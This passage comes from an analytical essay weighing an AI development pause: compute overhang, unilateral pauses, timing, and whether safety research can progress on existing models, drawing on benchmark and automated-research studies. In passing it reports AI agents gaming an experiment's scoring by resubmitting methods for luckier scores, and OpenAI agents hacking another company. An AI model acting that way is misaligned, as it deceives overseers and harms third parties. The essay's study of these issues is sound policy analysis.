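Belrose also supplied the most often quoted figures on overhang, the progress that builds up during a pause. PauseAI's *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* reproduces them. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power per dollar of graphics chips doubled every 2.5 years. If that continued through a pause, a dollar would buy 16 times as much computing power after ten years and 256 times as much after twenty. If governments lifted the pause all at once, developers could use the whole improvement immediately.

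In the worst case, capabilities would jump to where they would have been without a pause, so *h* would be 1 and the whole delay would be lost. Safety research would end up behind unless it had gone faster than normal in the meantime.

The length of the pause matters a lot here. At Belrose's rate, the computing power a dollar buys grows by only about 15% in six months. But companies also buy more chips every year, and Gan notes that the computing power used in training has doubled roughly every six months since the early 2010s. If that growth continued during a six-month pause, developers would have about twice as much computing power by the end.

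On the Future of Life Institute Podcast, Elmore argued that the overhang objection wrongly assumes everything else would stay the same during a pause. She said that data centres are by far the biggest customers for the chips used in AI, and that manufacturers would not keep making chips just to stockpile them. Investors would move their money elsewhere, and engineers would find other jobs and perhaps not come back. The host suggested that gamers and cryptocurrency miners would still buy chips. Elmore thought their demand was too small to keep chip development going at the same rate, but she was less sure about progress in algorithms, which she said were not her field.

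As evidence, Elmore cited Jeffrey Heninger's 2023 study for AI Impacts, *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* Heninger looked through several hundred graphs of technological progress for cases where an outside cause, such as a war or a ban, halted steady improvement and better components then allowed rapid catching up. He found one case that came close, the land speed record. The war stopped progress in 1939, but engineers kept developing jet engines for aircraft. In 1963 somebody put a jet engine in a car, and the record rose very fast for two years, though it never quite returned to the old trend.

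Fibre-optic cables appear to fit the pattern better, but the halt in that case had technical causes. American Prohibition was a real ban that legislators later reversed. Heninger could not find figures for production costs, but people drank less after Prohibition than before it, which does not suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper.

Heninger thinks overhang is rare partly because governments seldom lift a ban completely. In 1974 American scientists suspended experiments with recombinant DNA, then resumed them a year later under strict guidelines. Like Elmore, he also expects a ban to drive away money and talent and reduce demand for components. Jet engines were an exception because record-breaking cars were a tiny part of their market. AI companies are among the largest buyers of their chips, so a pause in AI should slow chip development far more than a pause in car racing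 slowed jet engines.

The study makes a complete catch-up look unlikely, but it is weaker evidence than its hundreds of graphs might suggest. Very few of those technologies were halted from outside and then fully released, so an overhang had few chances to appear. Heninger also notes that little money went into the land speed record. AI developers would have far more money and far stronger reasons to catch up. He still considers an overhang plausible, but not the most likely outcome.

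Elmore's reply also has a weakness. AI companies employ many safety researchers and, by her account, pay them well. If investment collapses, these researchers may lose their jobs too. The collapse that keeps *h* low could therefore also lower *f*, unless governments or charities take over the salaries.

PauseAI calls overhang a serious concern but thinks it unlikely. Its proposed limits on hardware and algorithms would reduce the build-up, though it concedes that software is harder to trace than chips. It also argues that nobody should lift the pause until they know how to build safe AI, however good chips have become. If the pause lasts that long, overhang hardly matters, but a longer pause puts more strain on the limits. At Belrose's rate, chips improve 32-fold over twelve and a half years and about a million-fold over fifty. Nobody can forecast chips fifty years ahead, but if the safety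 research takes that long, the pause clearly needs very strict hardware controls throughout.

Regulators could also control what happens after the pause ends. In Gan's scenario, computing power quadruples in a year. A company that waited a year could then follow its original development schedule with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the difference to speed up safety research rather than to shorten the delay. For this to work, regulators would need to stay in charge after lifting the pause.

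### Countries that do not pause

PauseAI and Elmore disagree about whether a country should pause on its own. PauseAI warns that if only one country pauses, a less cooperative one may build AGI first, and that such a pause might be worse than none. It therefore wants a treaty, with sanctions against countries that break it and, in extreme cases, military intervention. Elmore said on the podcast that the United States should pause even if other countries do not. She argued that if a neighbour is building a bomb that could blow up in his face, building your own does not make you safer. Even if China went on to destroy the world, she said, everyone would have lived a little longer. She added that the United States was ahead and should be willing to go first.

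The time gained from one country pausing alone depends on how far behind the next country is. Gan reports the AI Futures Project's estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead and that a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. After that, the rival would determine when dangerous systems arrive, and a longer American pause would delay them little further. With *f* at 0.8, the year would yield at most about ten months of safety research, and the United States would have given up its lead. In the cautious version of this, which Carlsmith calls "burning a lead," a developer slows down only for as long as it can stay in front.

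Even a pause that both countries join may become less stable over time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) presents an economic model that uses the same one-year estimate. In the model, the follower needs 12 months to catch up when a joint pause begins, but less than six after both sides have complied for two years, because computing power has kept growing. A follower that cheated could then catch up faster, just when the other side had come to trust it. Because this result depends on growth in computing power, it is another argument for limiting chips as well as training runs.

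Countries would not necessarily want to cheat on a pause. Carlsmith shows with an example that, contrary to a common assumption, racing is not always a country's best choice. Suppose a country thinks the risk of extinction is 50% if it races and wins, 60% if its rival wins, and 10% if both go slowly. It makes sense to race if the rival is racing, but if the rival holds back, racing raises the risk from 10% to 50%, and hardly any prize is worth that. Both sides racing and both sides waiting are then stable outcomes, and a government that visibly holds back makes it more likely that both will wait. This supports Elmore's idea of going first, but only if the other government also believes in the danger, since a government that thinks the risk is negligible will race regardless.

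### When to pause

Some people who take the danger seriously would rather pause later. Holden Karnofsky, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, wrote in 2023 that the world would pause at once if everyone shared his views. Since they don't, he favoured policies under which companies commit to stopping when tests find dangerous capabilities that they cannot yet protect against. People who disagree about how close the danger is could still agree on such a condition. He also feared that a hasty ban on large training runs that didn't cover chips or algorithms would lead to much faster progress when it ended. He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

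Others have argued for a "surgical pause" just before models become dangerous. The most advanced safe models would be the most similar to the dangerous ones, so researchers should learn more from a month studying them than from a month studying older models. The formula *P*(*f* − *h*) leaves this out because it counts every month of normal research as equally valuable.

Elmore thinks the idea is reckless because nobody knows at what point models become dangerous. Tests cover a limited set of questions, and she suspects that companies could already have built something dangerous without noticing. A late pause also leaves no margin for error. If the best permitted model is one step short of disaster, a few smuggled chips or a better algorithm could be enough to cause one, whereas an early pause can withstand some cheating. And if the reason for waiting is that researchers learn little about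 dangerous models from older ones, she does not see how anyone could use those older models to tell when to stop.

On Clearer Thinking, Meindertsma agreed that it is possible to pause too early and lose the benefits of AI. But he thought the next training run had a more than 1% chance of producing a dangerous system, and that this was reason enough to stop immediately.

Companies have since trained many stronger models without a catastrophe, and safety researchers have been able to study them. A pause in 2024 would have prevented this research, which counts in favour of not pausing then. But the lack of a catastrophe is little evidence that Meindertsma's estimate was wrong. At a risk of 1% per run, twenty runs in a row would pass safely about 82% of the time, so people who chose to wait could have been lucky.

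## Whether safety research can advance without new frontier models

Belrose argued in September 2023 that safety research would go badly during a pause. She reasoned that nobody gets a complex system right on the first try, so researchers need a feedback loop in which they observe how a model behaves, correct it and check the result. If governments had stopped AI at GPT-4, researchers could have tested their ideas only on GPT-4 and weaker models, which she thought people could "already align pretty well".

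Belrose thought researchers had little left to learn from GPT-4 because she could hardly imagine it being much better aligned, apart from its vulnerability to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions. Many would dispute that it was well aligned, since jailbreaks could still get harmful answers out of it. Belrose attributed this to a lack of robustness rather than of alignment, because a human assistant who sincerely wants to help can be tricked too.

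Belrose also argued that alignment and capabilities are "almost inseparable". One of her examples was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and training steers it towards the ones they prefer. RLHF made language models both better behaved and more useful. Objecting that RLHF is really capabilities research would, in her view, support her argument, because a law against capabilities research would then restrict alignment research too. She expected governments to vet safety projects for their effect on capabilities, and to slow them as the American drug regulator slows medical research.

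The worry about feedback also lies behind Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), published two weeks before the date on FLI's letter. Anthropic gave four reasons for doing safety research on frontier models. The most serious problems might arise only in systems near human level. Some safety methods work only on large models. Researchers need to know how a method's effects change as models grow. And if large models are very dangerous, convincing evidence of that will probably have to come from large models. *The Checklist*, a later plan by a safety researcher at Anthropic, went further and included keeping up with the frontier among the requirements for safety work.

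Anthropic admitted that this approach could speed up the arrival of dangerous technology. It also wrote that in a "near-pessimistic" scenario, the world might concentrate on safety research while "halting AI progress in the meantime". That plan makes sense only if safety research can make progress during a halt. The company has since become less willing to stop by itself. By September 2026 it had removed a pledge to halt development if it failed to control its models' risks, according to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026). *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the heads of frontier companies were calling for a slowdown that same month.

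### The years before GPT-3

Belrose thought alignment research had already been through one "pause", before OpenAI launched GPT-3 in 2020, and had produced very little. Researchers at the time had nothing like a general intelligence to study, so they worked on theory, argued about philosophy online and occasionally ran toy experiments. MIRI had admitted that its own efforts failed, and she considered Stuart Russell's research programme of 2016 mostly irrelevant to modern systems. Wrong ideas had also spread, because no experiment could refute them. She expected a new pause to cause another "winter", though she conceded that some good work would get done.

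Safety research before 2020 is a limited guide to what would happen during a pause. Researchers then had no capable models, but a pause would leave them the models that already exist. In 2023 they would have kept GPT-4, and today they would keep much stronger systems. The early years are decent evidence that safety research goes badly when there is nothing to experiment on, but they provide little evidence of how much the next model would help researchers who already have several.

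Belrose argued that researchers with access to a neural network can read and change every number inside it, as they cannot with a brain, and offered this as grounds for optimism about alignment. The same is true of a model that a company finished last year, so her argument is also a reason to think existing models could keep researchers busy.

The early field was also tiny. In The Inside View's *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*, an interview from early 2024, Elmore called it "a very marginal research community" and thought that the kind of attention governments gave to CERN or the Manhattan Project could make a big difference. On the Future of Life Institute Podcast, she added that MIRI was small and isolated and kept much of its work secret, so its disappointment might reflect those conditions rather than the type of research. She has a point, since money, staff and models all grew over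 the same few years and nobody can say which mattered most. But when the host of The Inside View asked whether anyone had actually advanced safety without advancing capabilities, she gave no example and instead asked, fairly, whether the newer research had made the progress that was needed.

Belrose's claim that models were already well aligned looks weaker now. *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) cites an incident, investigated by the independent evaluator METR, in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents hacked another company. Nobody could have observed this in GPT-4, but a pause that began now would leave researchers with plenty of misbehaviour they do not yet know how to prevent.

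### Exemptions and approved training runs

PauseAI accepts much of the critics' premise. It writes that most people think some incremental alignment work is necessary, and that a pause without exceptions might produce too little of it before someone careless builds a dangerous system. Besides the exemption for safety work that Elmore described, it proposes allowing training runs during the pause that a regulator has judged safe. Researchers could then learn from bigger systems, "if we can assure their safety".

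This condition is close to circular, because researchers would learn most from the models whose safety nobody can assure, and assuring it would require much of the research to be done already. Approved runs would help more under a weaker standard. For instance, a regulator might let a laboratory train a slightly larger model in isolation and study it without releasing it. But Meindertsma argued on Clearer Thinking that a dangerous model is a risk even while it is still in a data centre, because hackers might steal it or something might go wrong inside the laboratory.

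Elmore is more flexible. She said that if researchers had exhausted every other possibility, an international body modelled on CERN might build the next model purely for safety research. If nobody can assure the safety of larger models and alignment research stalls, PauseAI's fallback is to try to make people more intelligent through other technologies.

Meindertsma also replied to the feedback argument itself, doubting that companies were improving their models in careful steps. He argued that a training run costs so much that a company wants a large jump from each one, and that even the developers have trouble predicting what the next model will be able to do. This is a good criticism of how companies work, but it does little to refute Belrose's argument for a loop in which each model is only modestly more capable than the last. A regulator who approved only small steps might get closer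 to her ideal than the market does.

### Elmore's doubts about the method

Elmore told the podcast that she was "no subject matter expert" on whether safety research needs frontier models, but she was suspicious because a research method that requires companies to build bigger models also makes them billions. She also said that researchers enjoy working with the models and have status among their friends for doing so, while theoretical work is depressing and often goes nowhere. The feeling of progress may persuade them that they have chosen the right method.

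In his open letter *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), Bengio admits that for years he played down his colleagues' warnings and believed what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved. Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026 to join METR, writes that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety.

People who know the field well share Elmore's concern about incentives, but the companies' belief could be true even if they profit from it. Benton's complaint is about how much safety research companies do, not whether they should do it on frontier models. To answer Belrose, Elmore needs another method that works, and she was tentative about the candidates. She suggested starting with small models, since nobody fully understands even those, and progressing slowly under strong safeguards. She also mentioned a proposed design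 that is supposed to be safe from the outset, but admitted that she could not explain why it would be. She accepted that the companies' method might keep working as models grow, but did not want to depend on it entirely.

In her better argument, Elmore accepts the critics' premise that safety research needs new models. She said that nobody clears a minefield by stepping forward to see whether there is a mine. If researchers have to build a system to find out whether it is safe, she argued, that "might already be an admission" that it is too dangerous to build. Belrose and Elmore could therefore agree on the premise and still disagree about whether to pause.

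Belrose and Elmore disagree about how suddenly dangerous capabilities will appear. Belrose expects gradual progress, in which researchers notice a failure, survive it and use well-tested models to help align the next model. She agrees that a sudden jump would be very dangerous, and thinks almost all the catastrophic risk comes from that scenario. Elmore thinks there might be no further warning after the first serious one.

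### How closely safety follows capability

Belrose's claim that alignment and capabilities are inseparable is easier to test. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) compared safety benchmarks with general capability across 26 chat models. The paper combined each model's results on 12 ordinary tests, in subjects such as mathematics and reasoning, into a single capability score, then checked whether the models that ranked high on capability also ranked high on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% would mean that the two rankings were identical, and a negative correlation would mean that more capable models tended to do worse on the safety benchmark.

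| What the benchmark rewards | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising stronger AI | 88.8% |
| Recognising everyday moral rules | 82.2% |
| Not repeating common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| Giving the kind of answers people prefer | 78.7% |
| Not discriminating in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | −31.4% |
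| Not simply agreeing with the user (sycophancy) | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Scores on around half of the benchmarks correlated closely with capability. On those, a company can report better safety just by training a bigger model, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. The result for preferred answers fits Belrose's argument well, because RLHF trains models to give answers people prefer. The results in the bottom half of the table do not fit it, since more capable models were more sycophantic and knew more that could help somebody build a weapon. Progress on these problems has to come from something other than capabilities research.

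If scores on half the safety benchmarks in the study rise whenever models get bigger, a pause would stop that rise and make safety research appear to stall, though much of the lost progress would have been capability progress labeled as safety progress. Ren and colleagues advise researchers to leave such problems to larger models and work on those that will persist or get worse as models grow.

Researchers have to compare models of different sizes to know which problems get worse as models grow, as Anthropic argued, but they can do this without the newest model. The trend in sycophancy appeared among open models ranging from half a billion parameters to well over a hundred billion, all of which would remain available during a pause. However, a trend may not hold at sizes nobody has tried. The study also left out areas without established benchmarks, including interpretability, which much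 of the hope for a pause depends on.

During a pause, researchers would have to take an existing model and make it safer. Comparing models with each other cannot settle whether they can do this.

### AI agents as safety researchers

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to fix ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks, in open models of roughly two to seven billion parameters. For each failure, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked for up to two days. An agent read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour on a single chip and received a score on three to five benchmarks. Agents were not allowed to copy behaviour from a stronger model. A separate program rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's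 general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

The agents reduced all ten failures. Their leading methods also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains held up on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight safety researchers also spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of around 150 attempts.

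The experiment is strong evidence against the view that safety research must stall without new frontier models. The models were tiny by today's standards, and the agents made them safer without making them noticeably less capable. Chen and colleagues tested only for losses of capability, so some methods might also have improved the models in other ways, though half an hour of computation on one chip will not advance the frontier.

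Belrose could reply that frontier models did this research. A pause in 2023 would have prevented anyone from building Claude Opus 4.8, and the research would not exist. If a pause began today, the existing agents could continue working, but nobody could build better ones.

The details of a pause would matter too. PauseAI's example threshold for requiring approval was one billion parameters, which every model in the experiment exceeded. If the rule covered further training of existing models, and safety work had no real exemption, a regulator would have had to consider about 1,600 applications for this one study, which would make Belrose's comparison with drug regulation roughly right.

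The experiment is much less reassuring about future models. The agents improved an existing score on known failures. Chen and colleagues point out that some failures have no benchmark, because they are new or were too minor in weaker models for anyone to build one, so agents have no score to improve. They also expect harder failures to appear only in tasks that last for days, where each experiment takes longer, so alignment might improve more slowly than capabilities. Their argument is a more precise version of Anthropic's first reason for working at the frontier, and the results don't contradict it.

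In a smaller test, they used one frontier model, Claude Sonnet 5, to write training data for a slightly stronger one, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, the Opus model scored 65% on an audit of the ten failures, against 72% for the version that Anthropic released. This result is encouraging for anyone who hopes to use each model to help align the next. But the two models were close in ability, and the audit covered only known failures.

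The agents also need supervision. Chen and colleagues caught them cheating in 2.4% of cases, mostly by resubmitting the same method in the hope of a luckier score. The agents also seem to need people to decide what is worth researching. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could tell good proposals for safety research from worse ones. Experienced researchers scored proposals and discussed their disagreements, and Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs on which the researchers were confident and the scores were far apart. The best model they tested, Anthropic's Fable 5, chose the same proposal as the researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They estimated that another researcher would have agreed 77% of the time.

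With so few pairs, the margin of error for each model is about ten percentage points, so the ranking of the models means little. The experts' judgment is also an imperfect standard, since they agreed with each other only 53% of the time before discussion and filtering. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap. The result suggests that if a pause started with today's models, agents could do many of the experiments, but human researchers would still have to choose the direction and would need continued funding.

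### Who would pay

Many of those researchers work for AI companies and could lose their jobs if a pause drives investors away. The companies could keep earning money from existing models for a while, but managers who have to reduce costs may still cut the safety team, particularly if it has no new models to approve.

Charities already pay for some safety research. LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio founded to build safer models away from commercial pressure, launched with $30 million from donors including FLI (Fortune, 2025). Open Philanthropy has offered grants of $0.2 million to $5 million for research on AI evaluations. Chen and colleagues pay human researchers $150 an hour, or about $300,000 for a full working year. At that rate, LawZero's $30 million would cover a hundred people for one year if none of it went to chips.

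Some of the research is cheap, though. Chen and colleagues put the cost of an agent at about $4 an hour, so five agents working for two days cost less than $1,000, not counting the chips for training. A small charity could fund many such projects, but not large experiments on frontier models, which would also require the owners' permission. The test on the early version of Claude Opus 4.8 was possible because Anthropic had that version and let researchers use it.

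This complicates Bengio's October 2026 call for employees who prioritise safety to leave the frontier companies. If many left, safety research would depend less on company profits and would be more likely to survive a pause. But people who leave usually lose access to unreleased models and to the inner workings of released ones. As part of a pause, governments could require companies to open their models to outside researchers, and could pay those researchers with the public money that FLI asked for in 2023. They would need to arrange both before the pause began, because a safety researcher who loses a job is unlikely to wait a year for a grant.
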